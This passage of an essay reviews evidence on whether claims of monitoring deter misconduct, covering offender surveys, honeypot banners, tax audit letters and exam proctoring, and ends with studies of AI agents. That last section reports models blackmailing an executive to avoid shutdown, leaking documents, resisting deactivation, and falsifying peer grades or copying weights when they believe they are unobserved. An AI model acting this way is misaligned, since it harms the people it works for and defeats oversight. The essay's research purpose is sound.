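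Two police publicity campaigns tried to change these beliefs. The Northumbria campaign announced that mobile cameras would supplement the fixed ones, and the share of drivers who thought they were "very likely" to get caught rose from 54% to 60%. The West Midlands campaign was meant to suggest that the police had lowered the trigger speed, but drivers' estimates of the trigger speed and of their own risk barely changed. Corbett and Simon describe this campaign as rather unfocused, which may be why it failed. The Northumbria increase may be partly due to other news about cameras, because at least a fifth of drivers in Surrey, where the researchers were not testing any campaign, also came to think that the risk on other main roads had risen.

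Corbett and Simon nevertheless recommended more local publicity. They also wanted the police to keep using mobile cameras, even in smaller numbers than the publicity implied, which amounts to advising a coverage bluff. But they did not think bluffing was enough, and urged the police to maintain and preferably increase the real risk of detection.

### Learning from escapes and arrests

Experience affects beliefs more clearly than publicity does. Lochner's other survey followed a national sample that included 918 males aged 11 to 17 in 1976. Interviewers asked them about their perceived risk of arrest in early 1984 and again in early 1987. The table shows how much lower the second answer was among men who had committed the offense in between than among men who had given the same first answer but had not committed it. The last column shows the additional effect of an arrest for any property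 or violent crime. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Offense | Average perceived risk | Effect of offending, in points | Additional effect of an arrest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $5 or less | 34% | −12 (3) | +7 (8) |
| Theft of more than $50 | 58% | −9 (6) | +7 (8) |
| Break-in | 62% | −26 (7) | +18 (8) |
| Attack | 72% | −19 (4) | +12 (8) |

Offending lowered the perceived risk in every row, and only the estimate for larger thefts could easily be chance. The arrest estimates are all positive, but only the one for break-ins is clearly different from zero. The arrest effects look smaller partly because men who were arrested had usually committed several crimes. When Lochner counted individual events, each break-in lowered the perceived risk by about 4 points and each arrest raised it by about 15. At those rates, a burglar's perceived risk would hold steady only if he were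 arrested about once every four break-ins. The official arrest rate for burglary was about 7%, so most burglars would come to feel safer.

The drop in perceived risk may come before the offending rather than result from it. A man might decide for some other reason that burglary is safe, start breaking in, and report the lower risk only at his next interview. Lochner answers that this could not explain why an arrest raises the perceived risk. But his estimates of the effect of arrests are imprecise, which weakens this answer. In the survey of boys, the estimate even turned slightly negative when he allowed for stable differences between individuals.

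Better evidence on arrests comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study in which researchers repeatedly interviewed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix, most of them guilty of felonies, over seven years. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the results. Anwar and Loughran (2011) found that an arrest raised the perceived risk by about 5% on average, divided by the number of crimes committed, so an arrest after ten crimes would count for a tenth as much as an arrest after one. Undetected crimes lowered the perceived risk. Offenders with long careers revised their beliefs less, as the Beta example predicts for people with many past cases to draw on.

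Offenders' experience with one type of crime also didn't change the risk they perceived for other types. An arrest for stealing changed their perceived risk of arrest for stealing, but not for assault. If other violators learn the same way, people who discover that a monitor misses one kind of misconduct may still fear that it will catch another.

The Beta example assumes that people never forget, but the boys in Lochner's study did. After he accounted for each boy's usual estimate of the risk of being caught, less than 6% of a deviation from it carried over to the following year. A bluff could therefore recover if violators stopped testing it, because their estimates would drift back up. The fear caused by publicized catches would also fade, which is a problem for a monitor that relies on them.

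News that someone got away with a crime seems to spread mainly between people who know each other well. In one of Lochner's estimates, boys whose brothers had sold drugs lowered their perceived risk of being caught by 8 points, about as much as boys who had sold drugs themselves. Crime victims, who often know that the offender got away, did not lower theirs. Both results are rough, since only about a quarter of the boys had a sibling in the survey, and the data on victims don't record whether the police made an arrest.

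All these studies depend on what people admit to an interviewer, and most participants were young men or boys. The Pathways sample consists of teenagers who had already been in serious trouble, so its figures may not apply to a middle-aged tax evader or a company deciding whether to break an export rule.

### Frequent offenders know most

People who frequently break a rule have more chances to learn the true detection rate, and their estimates are usually closer to it. The boys in Lochner's study put the risk of arrest for car theft at 61% on average, but those who had stolen something worth more than $50 put it at 50%. When Lochner weighted the answers by the number of thefts each boy had committed, the average fell to 39%.

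A similar pattern appears in Corbett and Simon's study of drivers, where the camera bluff was most convincing to people who hardly needed deterring. They sorted drivers into four groups: "conformers," who had always kept to the limit; the "deterred," who slowed down because of cameras; "manipulators," who braked for the camera and then sped up again; and "defiers," who ignored it. Manipulators were the least likely to say they had guessed the trigger speed, and in the West Midlands they gave the lowest and most realistic estimates of how many cameras were live. Among defiers, 39% thought they were unlikely to get caught driving above 45 mph, compared with 6% or 7% of conformers and deterred drivers.

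Part of this pattern comes from selection, since people who think the risk is low are more likely to offend. Kleck and his colleagues found no significant difference between the beliefs of criminals and non-criminals. Even the most active thieves were badly informed, because their estimate of 39% was about four times the official arrest rate for car theft. A bluff can therefore keep working even after people have tested it many times.

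### From beliefs to behavior

Boys who believed the risk was higher were less likely to steal in the following year. According to Lochner's estimates, a 10-point increase in perceived risk was associated with an almost 5% lower probability of stealing a car. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that a bluff that raised perceived risk by 50 points would reduce the probability of car theft by only about a fifth. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms* describes a longer-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which people who perceived a higher risk at 18 reported less crime at 26.

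Measuring people's beliefs before their behavior reduces the problem of reverse causation, but cautious people may both expect to get caught and behave well for other reasons. To check this, Lochner tested whether fear of arrest for car theft also predicted smoking and drinking. It predicted them only weakly, which suggests that general caution is not the whole explanation.

The effect of perceived risk on offending may depend on where the belief starts. Loughran and colleagues report that among the Pathways offenders, changes in perceived risk made no difference below about 30%. Paternoster suggested the same threshold. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell faster. With such an audience, a bluff that raised the perceived risk from 5% to 25% would not reduce offending.

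In Barnum and Nagin's experiment, news of extra patrols raised the perceived risk of a ticket by nearly 30% in relative terms, yet drivers in both groups put their chance of speeding at about 50% when the car was keeping up with traffic. Based on the study's overall link between perceived risk and intentions, the news should have lowered intentions by only about 3 percentage points, which a comparison of this size could easily miss.

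### Uncertainty about the risk

Under the deterrence rule, only a person's average estimate of the detection rate matters, so someone who is sure it is 10% should behave just like someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. But people often dislike not knowing the odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In the standard demonstration, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, even when the average payoff is the same.

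If would-be violators feel this way, a monitor could deter more by being vague. The effect seems to depend on how high the risk already looks. Barnum and Nagin describe a laboratory experiment on tax evasion in which vagueness reduced cheating when the chance of getting caught was around 10% but increased it when the chance was around 90%. An uncertain person has more room to imagine a higher risk when the chance is near zero, and more room to imagine a lower one when getting caught is nearly certain.

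Loughran and colleagues found that uncertainty strengthened deterrence among the Pathways offenders too, but only for crimes committed for money and only when the perceived risk was low. They had to infer uncertainty from how much a person's answers varied between crimes. Barnum and Nagin asked drivers to rate how sure they were of their risk estimates on a six-point scale. Among drivers who put the risk of a ticket at 18% or less, each step toward "very unsure" lowered the stated chance of speeding by 3.4 points. Their coefficients imply that the effect shrank to about 0.9 points at higher perceived risks, although Barnum and Nagin say it reversed. They also cite a 2016 study that found no separate deterrent effect of uncertainty.

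Vagueness is thus most promising for a monitor that people already consider weak. It doesn't require a bluff. Loughran and colleagues suggest that police could create the same uncertainty by rotating real patrols unpredictably between places and offenses. The effect may also wear off, since the people who drove most often in Barnum and Nagin's study were the surest of their estimates.

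## Experiments that told people they were being watched

Surveys cannot fully separate the fear of getting caught from general caution. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to tell about monitoring, and they have done this with computer intruders, taxpayers and people looking for pornography online. Most experimenters told the truth about the monitoring, so their trials measure the effect of believing a claim rather than the effect of lying. But the recipients usually had no way to check, so a false claim might have worked just as well until something exposed it.

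### Surveillance notices on decoy computers

The most direct tests of a bare claim of surveillance used honeypots, computers that researchers set up for intruders to break into. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) reports one such trial, run at a large American public university over seven months in 2013. The honeypots rejected a preset number of an attacker's password guesses, then accepted one and let the attacker use the machine for 30 days. About half of the 660 computers that attackers entered displayed a notice at every login that began "This system is under continuous surveillance" and warned that all activity would leave a record.

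The researchers also installed monitoring software on about half the computers, independently of the notice. This left 155 computers with only the notice, 164 with only the software, 169 with both and 172 with neither. Comparing the notice-only computers with those that had neither isolates the effect of the notice. But the notice was true even on computers without the software, because the researchers recorded what intruders typed on every computer.

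START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a summary from the University of Maryland consortium that hosted the work, reports that the notice did not keep intruders away. Computers with the notice had an average of 4.48 intrusions, and those without it had 4.44. But among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds on their first visit, those who saw the notice were 8% less likely to type any commands. This would be a real benefit, because an intruder who types nothing cannot steal or damage anything.

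The second intrusion showed a similar split. On computers where nobody had typed commands during the first intrusion, intruders typed commands during the second in 38% of cases with the notice and 47% without it. Where someone had typed commands during the first, the figures were 67% with the notice and 63% without it.

Wilson and colleagues describe these results as modest support for restrictive deterrence. But the comparison can mislead, because the intruders sorted themselves into these groups after the notice appeared. Some people who would have looked around for ten seconds and left might instead spend a minute reading the notice and then leave. They would then count among the intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds and typed nothing, so the notice would seem to have reduced typing even though it changed nobody's plans. Random assignment protects the comparison of all 660 machines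 from this error, but not the comparisons within subgroups.

Earlier experiments by the same group used a longer notice, which threatened civil and criminal penalties and warned that the university might give evidence to the police. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, by Maimon, Sobesto and Cukier, reports tests of it on 86 computers and then on another 502. The notice did not make intruders more likely to leave at once or make them return less often, but it shortened their visits. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on machines with a fast internet connection. That fits the deterrence rule, since a fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful for attacking others, which raises the gain from staying.

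An intruder can do harm even in a short visit, for example by installing a program and leaving. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, therefore examined whether intruders moved around the system's folders or changed who could access its files. The notice made these actions less likely among intruders who had broken in through an ordinary user account, but had no effect on those with an administrator account, which gives full control of the machine. This comparison by account type is sounder than the one based on length of stay, because intruders got their account before they saw the notice.

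Intruders used administrator accounts in 415 of the 553 intrusions that the researchers analyzed, so the notice failed in about three quarters of the intrusions, including those that could do the most damage. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, takes the results to mean that the notice does not deter intruders. An administrator can often delete a system's logs, which may be why a warning about records had less effect on this group. These intruders may also have been more skilled.

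### Why the notices have an "ineffective" rating

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime-prevention programs, reviewed these three studies and rated the notices "Ineffective." The rating was based on whether the notices achieved their stated goals of stopping intruders from using the computer and keeping them from coming back. Across all the machines in each trial, they did neither. CrimeSolutions acknowledges the shorter visits but calls the effect small.

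The researchers who ran the trials don't dispute this. They tested for restrictive deterrence, an easier standard under which a warning succeeds if intruders still break in but do a little less. The rating is the better guide for a system owner who hopes a warning will keep people out. An owner who already has other defenses might reasonably add a notice anyway, because it costs almost nothing.

A larger trial gives some reason to think the notices have slightly more effect than the rating suggests. Sobesto (2015), in *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*, followed 2,914 honeypots over 19 months and counted how many of them intruders used to attack other computers. As before, half the machines ran monitoring programs, which an intruder could find by listing the running programs.

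| Group | Computers | Computers used in attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 710 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Notice only | 763 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Visible monitoring programs only | 694 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Both | 747 | 18 | 2.4% |

Sobesto compared the four groups and found no significant difference. But combining the two groups with the notice, as Wilson and colleagues did in their own analysis, shows that intruders used 2.3% of the machines with a notice and 3.6% of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25.

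That result depends on a single machine without a notice, from which intruders launched 183 attacks. If that machine is left out, they launched 250 attacks from computers with the notice and 178 from the others. So the notice may have reduced the number of machines that intruders misused without reducing the number of attacks. The trial is also not an independent check on the earlier ones, because it used the same network as the trial by Wilson and colleagues, overlapped with it in time, and came from the same research team.

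The visible monitoring programs made no difference, probably because few intruders looked for them. Someone listed the running programs on only 17 of the 86 machines that intruders used in attacks. The notice didn't make intruders more suspicious either. Over a longer, 31-month period, intruders from the five most common countries checked who or what else was active on the system in 693 sessions with the notice and 711 without it.

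The notices did little partly because some of the "intruders" were automated scripts, which a warning cannot deter. Sobesto points out that others may not have read English. Sobesto also suggests that even people who understood the notices had good reason to think that nobody was watching, or that nobody watching intended to act, if they came back to a hacked computer and found that the stolen password still worked.

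*Who Are You?* (Smith, 2017) tested a series of more pointed messages, which implied that someone had noticed the intruder in particular. The results did not support most of Smith's predictions that intruders would type different commands or return from a different internet address. Smith notes that intruders who consider themselves untraceable may not see detection as much of a risk. This is a possible problem for the idea of saving scarce monitoring capacity for people who have just made their first attempt, because telling them that they have been noticed may not be enough unless they also believe that someone can identify them.

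### Letters about tax audits

Unlike the owner of a hacked computer, a tax authority knows the recipient's name and address and can impose a penalty. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) describes a letter that the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent in January 1995 to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers before they filed their returns. The department told them that it would closely examine their next state and federal returns, contact them about any discrepancies, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. It then began examining every recipient's returns, so the threat was real.

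Recipients with low and middle incomes reported more income and paid more tax than a control group. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal, 2001) found that the effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. For taxpayers who had no business or farm income and did not pay estimated tax in advance, it was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense because employers report wages to the tax authority and most wage earners have little to hide.

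High earners reacted differently. Coleman describes their response as mixed, with little net effect on taxes, while Christian and colleagues found that high earners' reported tax fell sharply compared with the control group's. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation, in which case someone who knows an audit is coming might report a low figure as an opening offer. If so, a credible and truthful announcement of certain inspection can backfire with people who expect to bargain over the result.

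The department also tested a letter offering extra help with tax forms, which had no net effect. Of two other letters that did not threaten an audit, one raised payments modestly. It told people that most taxpayers are honest and that a small number of deliberate cheats owe most of the unpaid tax. Coleman notes that some recipients may have taken these two letters as a hint of an audit. Taxpayers whose previous return the department had corrected were among those who responded to both the audit letter and the honesty letter, perhaps because they already knew that the department checked returns.

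A later trial, in Uruguay, tested firms instead of individuals. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019) worked with the national tax authority to send certified letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms received only general information about the authority. Others received the same letter with an added paragraph giving the probability of an audit within three years and the typical penalty for evasion. Over the next 12 months, firms that received the audit paragraph paid 6.3% more value-added tax than those that received the general letter.

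Bergolo and colleagues say that this cut evasion by 24%, which they get by dividing 6.3% by the estimated evasion rate of 26%. The true reduction is probably smaller, though still large for one sheet of paper. A firm that evades 26 of every 100 pesos it owes pays 74, and 6.3% of 74 is about 4.7, or 18% of the 26 it evades.

Firms' payments for earlier periods rose by 38%, compared with about 4% for current ones, which suggests that they were correcting past returns in case of an audit. A different letter, which explained that evading taxes doubled the chance of an audit, raised payments by 7.4%. A third, which described the schools, patrol cars and doctors that the country could afford if evasion fell, raised payments by an estimated 4.3%, though this could be due to chance.

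Bergolo and colleagues also review trials in Austria and Denmark. Fellner and colleagues (2013) found that letters about enforcement increased payment of public broadcasting fees in Austria, while moral appeals had no significant effect. Kleven and colleagues (2011) found that letters about audits improved tax compliance in Denmark.

### Whether the size of the stated risk mattered

The Uruguayan letters quoted different audit probabilities without lying. For each firm, the researchers drew a random sample of 50 similar firms and reported how many of those the authority had audited. Audit rates vary a lot between samples that small, so the quoted probability ranged from 2% to 25%, with an average of 11.7%.

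Firms whose letters quoted a higher risk did not pay more, contrary to what the deterrence rule predicts. Letters that quoted a risk of 2% to 5% raised payments by 8.8%, and those that quoted 19% to 25% raised them by 5.6%. The size of the stated penalty, which ranged from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax, made no difference either.

These estimates are less conclusive than the headline result. At the upper end of their margin of error, a letter quoting a 25% chance of audit could still have raised payments by about 8% more than a letter quoting 5%, which is larger than the whole average effect of the audit paragraph. But Bergolo and colleagues can firmly reject the much stronger response predicted by the standard economic model of tax evasion, in which firms treat evasion as a gamble and weigh the odds and the penalty.

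A second test covered a separate group of about 4,600 firms that the authority considered high-risk. Half were told that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and half that they had a 50% chance, and the authority committed to auditing at those rates. The firms told 50% paid an estimated 10% more, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. The two groups had also differed by almost as much in the opposite direction before the letters went out, so the result may reflect chance differences between the groups.

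Trials in other countries found similar results. According to Bergolo and colleagues, letters in a German trial on a church tax had nearly the same effect whether they gave an audit probability of 10%, 20% or 50%. In Denmark, it made a negligible difference whether letters announced a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit. The Danish result is less informative because employers there already report most people's income to the authorities, which leaves little for an audit to uncover.

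The firms' beliefs are even harder to reconcile with the deterrence rule. About nine months after the Uruguayan letters, the researchers surveyed the firms. Those that had received no audit figures put the chance of an audit within three years at 40.7% on average, more than three times the true rate, compared with 35.2% among those that had received the figures. The letter therefore seems to have lowered the perceived risk while raising tax payments.

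Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked through fear rather than calculation. In their account, an owner who opens a letter about audits starts to worry about them, whatever number the letter gives. Another possible explanation is that some owners suspected the authority had singled them out, although the letter explained that the selection was random. The survey is also weak evidence, since it compared only 365 firms with 137, and the person who answered it may not have been the one who read the letter.

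If the finding holds, a tax authority gains little by exaggerating its audit rate, because the letters with the lowest true figures worked about as well as the rest. The finding also eases the worry that publishing a low detection rate will encourage violations among people who overestimate it. That worry may remain for other monitors, because these firms received their figures from an institution that everyone knows can audit them. A low figure posted on a website, with no letter or official behind it, might reassure people that they are unlikely to be caught.

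### How long the effect lasted

The effect of the audit paragraph in Uruguay stayed between roughly 6% and 9% in each quarter of the first year. In the second year it fell to less than half of that and was no longer statistically significant. In a similar trial in Chile, the effect had practically disappeared after 18 months. Lochner found a similar pattern among American boys, whose perceived risk of arrest moved back toward their usual estimate within about a year.

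Most firms would not have had an audit in that time, so the effect may have declined either because owners stopped thinking about the letter or because they noticed that nothing had happened. A second letter should restore the effect if owners have forgotten the first, but it should work less well than the first if they have learned that nothing follows. The Uruguayan trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because each firm received only one letter.

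### Sham lie detectors and online warnings

In a procedure called the bogus pipeline, psychologists connect a participant to an impressive machine and falsely claim that it can read their true attitudes. Often they first stage a demonstration in which the machine appears to detect answers that the participant gave earlier. Roese and Jamieson's 1993 meta-analysis of two decades of such experiments found that people who believed in the machine gave less flattering answers about themselves. The staged demonstration imitates the outside verification that makes an honest monitor believable, and it works because participants can't test the machine themselves.

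A 2007 study by Damphousse and colleagues in an Oklahoma jail came closer to real enforcement. Interviewers asked arrestees about recent drug use while using voice stress analysis, software that supposedly detects lies from a speaker's voice and that some governments have also used on benefit claimants. Urine tests showed who was lying. The software caught only about 15% of the lies, but far fewer arrestees lied than in earlier interviews without it. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so some of that drop may have had other causes.

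Both situations favor the bluffer because the claim concerns one person, who sits in front of the machine and must answer within seconds. They cannot ask anyone else whether it works, and they learn nothing from lying once without consequences if nobody tells them the result.

Online warnings reach people under worse conditions, but they can arrive before the offense. Prichard and colleagues studied men who clicked on an advertisement for a fake website offering "barely legal" pornography, a stand-in for illegal images of children, which researchers could not offer. Men who saw a warning before they could enter were less likely to go on to the site than men who saw none. Those who were warned had only clicked an advertisement, so turning back meant giving up little, whereas the honeypot intruders had already broken into the computer when they saw the notice and still had the reward ahead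 of them. The fake website also drew people who were curious about something legal, so its results may not apply to committed offenders looking for illegal material.

### An exam monitor that missed the cheats

The jail study suggests that a tool can deter lies it would rarely catch, and the same may be true of exam software and cheating. Proctorio is a commercial program that uses a student's webcam, microphone and keyboard to flag suspicious behavior during an online exam. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested it at the University of Twente in the Netherlands (*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*). They paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam and asked six of them to cheat, preferably by technical means. They asked five others to act nervous, to see whether that triggered false alarms.

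Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. Three ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that let them use other programs undetected. Two received help over a voice call, and one used paper notes and a phone. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. Bergmans and colleagues then tried adjusting the settings to expose the students they knew had cheated, but found no way to catch three of them.

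Six cheaters are too few to establish a detection rate. If Proctorio caught 39% of such cheaters, it would miss all six about 5% of the time. The cheaters were computer science students who could plan together, so they were more capable than most. A Proctorio spokesperson told Motherboard that other studies had used larger and more varied samples. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a high detection rate for technically skilled cheaters.

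Most of the students nevertheless believed that monitoring would deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues therefore compared it to a placebo, which helps because people believe that it works or might work. The comparison goes a little too far, because webcam monitoring would probably catch two students who sat side by side and shared answers. None of the cheaters tried anything so obvious. The software may therefore deter crude cheating because it can detect it, and depend on students' beliefs only to deter more technical methods.

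The Twente trial measured detection and asked students for their opinion. It did not measure deterrence, since the researchers had told the cheaters to cheat and nobody's grade was at stake. Exam results are better evidence on behavior. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell, who found that average scores in two online courses dropped by 10% to 20% after the courses introduced webcam monitoring. Scores would be expected to drop if many students had been cheating and stopped. But monitoring can also lower scores by making honest students anxious, which is how another research team explained a smaller gap of 3%.

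Bergmans and colleagues suggest that a human invigilator watching a small group live, without recording, would prevent just as much cheating. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a university can deter cheating just as well without implying that its software catches cheating it misses.

### What separates the claims that worked

These trials differ in audience, offense and message, so comparing them can suggest why some claims worked but cannot prove it. The most obvious difference is that tax letters went to named people, while the honeypot notices went to whoever logged in. A name alone was not enough, because in Uruguay every firm received a certified letter in its own name, and those whose letters also mentioned audits paid more than those whose letters didn't. A name may make the rest of the message believable by showing that the sender can find the recipient.

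The threatened punishment probably has to be plausible too, although its size doesn't seem to matter. A tax authority can collect a fine from a registered firm, but an American university can do little to a hacker abroad. Sobesto compared intruders from different countries, expecting those in the United States to be more cautious because American police could reach them. The results showed no clear pattern. Intruders with American addresses typed commands on 40 first visits to machines with the notice and 46 to machines without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Attackers can also route their connections through another country, so an intruder with an American address may not be in the United States.

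The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people less responsive to warnings. Intruders who had already typed commands ignored the notice, as did those with administrator accounts, which fits the survey finding that frequent offenders are harder to deter. But experience of enforcement can make a warning more convincing, as it seems to have done for the Minnesotans whose earlier returns the department had corrected. In Uruguay, the letters worked about equally well on firms regardless of their audit history.

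Repetition may explain more of the gap between the tax letters and the honeypot notices than any of these. Intruders test the claim that they are being watched each time they log in without consequences, and the honeypots let them do this for 30 days, showing the notice every time. A taxpayer files once a year and may wait several years to find out whether there will be an audit. In the earlier learning example, 21 undetected violations discredited a bluff. An intruder who logs in every day could reach that number in three weeks, while someone who cheats on an annual tax return would need 21 years.

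## Experiments that told AI models they were being watched

Companies now let AI agents schedule work, update customer records and edit files, so the worker being monitored can be software. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model with the wrong goals inside a government agency can pose much the same risk as a disloyal employee, and that agencies should monitor such models continuously. Some organizations also try to deter human insiders by making them feel they would get caught. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes a version of this for AI, but its message is aimed at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model rather than at the model itself.

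A developer can tell a model that it will be audited by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. This takes little effort, whether or not anyone carries out the audits. A language model responds to the text it is given as well as to its training, so the claim alone might change its behavior.

### Stated odds of an audit

Most of the tests use a fictional scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model works with a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

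*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 paper, reports tests of Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and R1 in which the system prompt also gave the probability of an audit, set at 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. Harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, as the stated probability rose. In the Uruguayan tax letters, by contrast, the size of the stated risk made no clear difference.

The declines still leave a lot of blackmail. Even a 49-point fall from Opus 4's original rate of 96% would leave a model blackmailing in 47% of runs. Part of the fall may also come from using a zero probability of audit as the starting point, because telling a model that nobody will check could encourage blackmail more than not mentioning audits.

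It is also unclear what a model that already faces shutdown would fear from an audit. Perhaps the audit would foil the blackmail, so the model would gain nothing from it. When the researchers instead warned of harm to others, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent, they found no consistent change, although the models generally acknowledged these consequences in their reasoning.

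As the audit probability rose, the models engaged with it more in their written reasoning. This looks like calculation, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerated parts of four models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario and found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed.

In another condition, the prompt explicitly described the scenario as a behavioral evaluation. Sonnet 4's harmful behavior fell to about the level it showed under a high audit probability, R1's fell partway, and Opus 4's barely changed. An audit notice may therefore deter Sonnet 4 simply by suggesting that someone is examining it. That explanation fits Opus 4 poorly, because it responded to the audit probability but barely to the evaluation description.

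The Opus 4 result seems to contradict a figure from the original Anthropic study. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as finding that Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was a test. In that comparison, however, the model sorted its own runs into groups, much as the honeypot intruders did by staying or leaving. Whatever led it to call a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely, so the gap doesn't show what effect a label would have.

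### Notices that gave no odds

*From 8B to Frontier*, a May 2026 study of 22 models from nine developers, covered a wider range of models and offenses. In the "monitored" version, the prompt told the model that a compliance team would review its actions. In the "unmonitored" version, it told the model that no human would review them. A third version had a plain instruction not to jeopardize human safety. The table shows how often three of the models misbehaved, with 100 runs per condition.

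| Model and offense | No added text | "Unmonitored" | "Monitored" | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 91% | 95% | 71% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail | 94% | 98% | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaking documents | 54% | 87% | 65% | 12% |

The notice clearly reduced blackmail by GPT-4.1 and had no effect on DeepSeek V3.2. The result for V4 Pro depends on which prompts are compared. The researchers describe a 22-point swing between the monitored and unmonitored prompts, but the model leaked 11 points more often with the monitoring notice than with no added text. With 100 runs per prompt, that difference could be chance, but the results show no sign that the notice helped. Most of the swing came from telling the model that nobody was watching.

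Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller effect. They gave 15 models decisions that affected the models themselves, such as whether a hospital pharmacy agent should report its own faulty dose checks and be deactivated as a result. In one version of each scenario, the agent was told that nobody would see what it did, and in another, that a regulator or outside reviewer would receive the full log. The agent protected itself and blocked the outcome its principal needed in 24% of episodes in the first version. The rate was about 4 points lower in the second, with a margin of error from a 9-point fall to a 1-point rise.

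The direction of the effect varies across other studies. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which telling one model that the user would later read its spreadsheet increased scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own) by up to 25 points. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that oversight had a limited effect on whether agents schemed in preliminary tests.

Even when a notice changes a model's behavior, it may only shift the misconduct to times when the model thinks it is unwatched. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that acted to save other models from shutdown without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model assigned to grade its peers would in some cases pretend to grade accurately when it thought humans were monitoring it. When it thought they weren't, it falsified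 the scores or secretly copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. A claim of constant monitoring would have to convince such a model that it is always being watched.

Two further studies measured how models write rather than whether they misbehave. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and checked whether 11 models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. They did so in 20.7% of trials with an ordinary prompt and in 21.8% when the models were told that their reasoning was being monitored and logged. Stronger wording, including a warning that the system would flag hidden influences, raised the rate by at most 6.3 points over the basic notice, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

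Directly telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%. But with that instruction, models also reported hints in 68% of trials that contained none. Mehta counted mentions by matching keywords, with no human check, so the percentages are approximate.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. Vocabulary variety grew by 24.9% over a debate when the prompt said university researchers were observing and evaluating the debate, and by 20.6% when the prompt said nobody was. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference in vocabulary was between observed debates and those with a passive audience, in which variety grew by 17.7%.

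The data don't support Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's further argument that human observers affect models more than automated ones do. The result for debates under an automated auditor, 22.2%, did not differ significantly from that of any other condition. The paper's title also claims more than the experiment can show, since a richer vocabulary is not evidence of better conduct.

### A threat compared with a way out

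Giving the model an alternative to blackmail had a much larger effect. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) borrowed methods that employers use to manage insider risk and ran the blackmail scenario on ten models, with 66,600 samples in total. Without any countermeasure, the models blackmailed in 38.73% of samples on average. Providing a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review reduced the rate to 1.21%. Also adding compliance bulletins to the emails the model read reduced it to 0.85%.

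The channel therefore accounts for about 99% of the total reduction. The bulletins were added after the channel, when little blackmail remained, and removed about 30% of it, so their small share of the total doesn't prove that they are weak. Their effect without the channel could be larger or smaller.

The deterrence rule suggests why offering an alternative might reduce misbehavior so much: the agent gains less by violating. Suppose blackmail is worth 10 to the agent and the sanction is 100, so the threshold for deterrence is a 10% chance of being caught. If the agent could get a fair hearing worth 9 instead, blackmail would gain it only 1 more, and the threshold would drop to 1%. Even a monitor truthfully described as catching 2% of violations would then deter blackmail.

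Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, blocking fell from 24% to 12%, a drop about three times the estimated effect of the outside reviewer. They changed several sentences to lower the stakes and only one to add the reviewer, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Still, both studies suggest that an operator should consider what the agent stands to lose before exaggerating the chance of detection.

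However, the channel mixes two influences, because an independent review gives the model a way to object and also implies that someone will look at what the model has been doing. A cleaner experiment would compare a review the model can request with one that happens regardless, and test both with and without a stated chance of detection.

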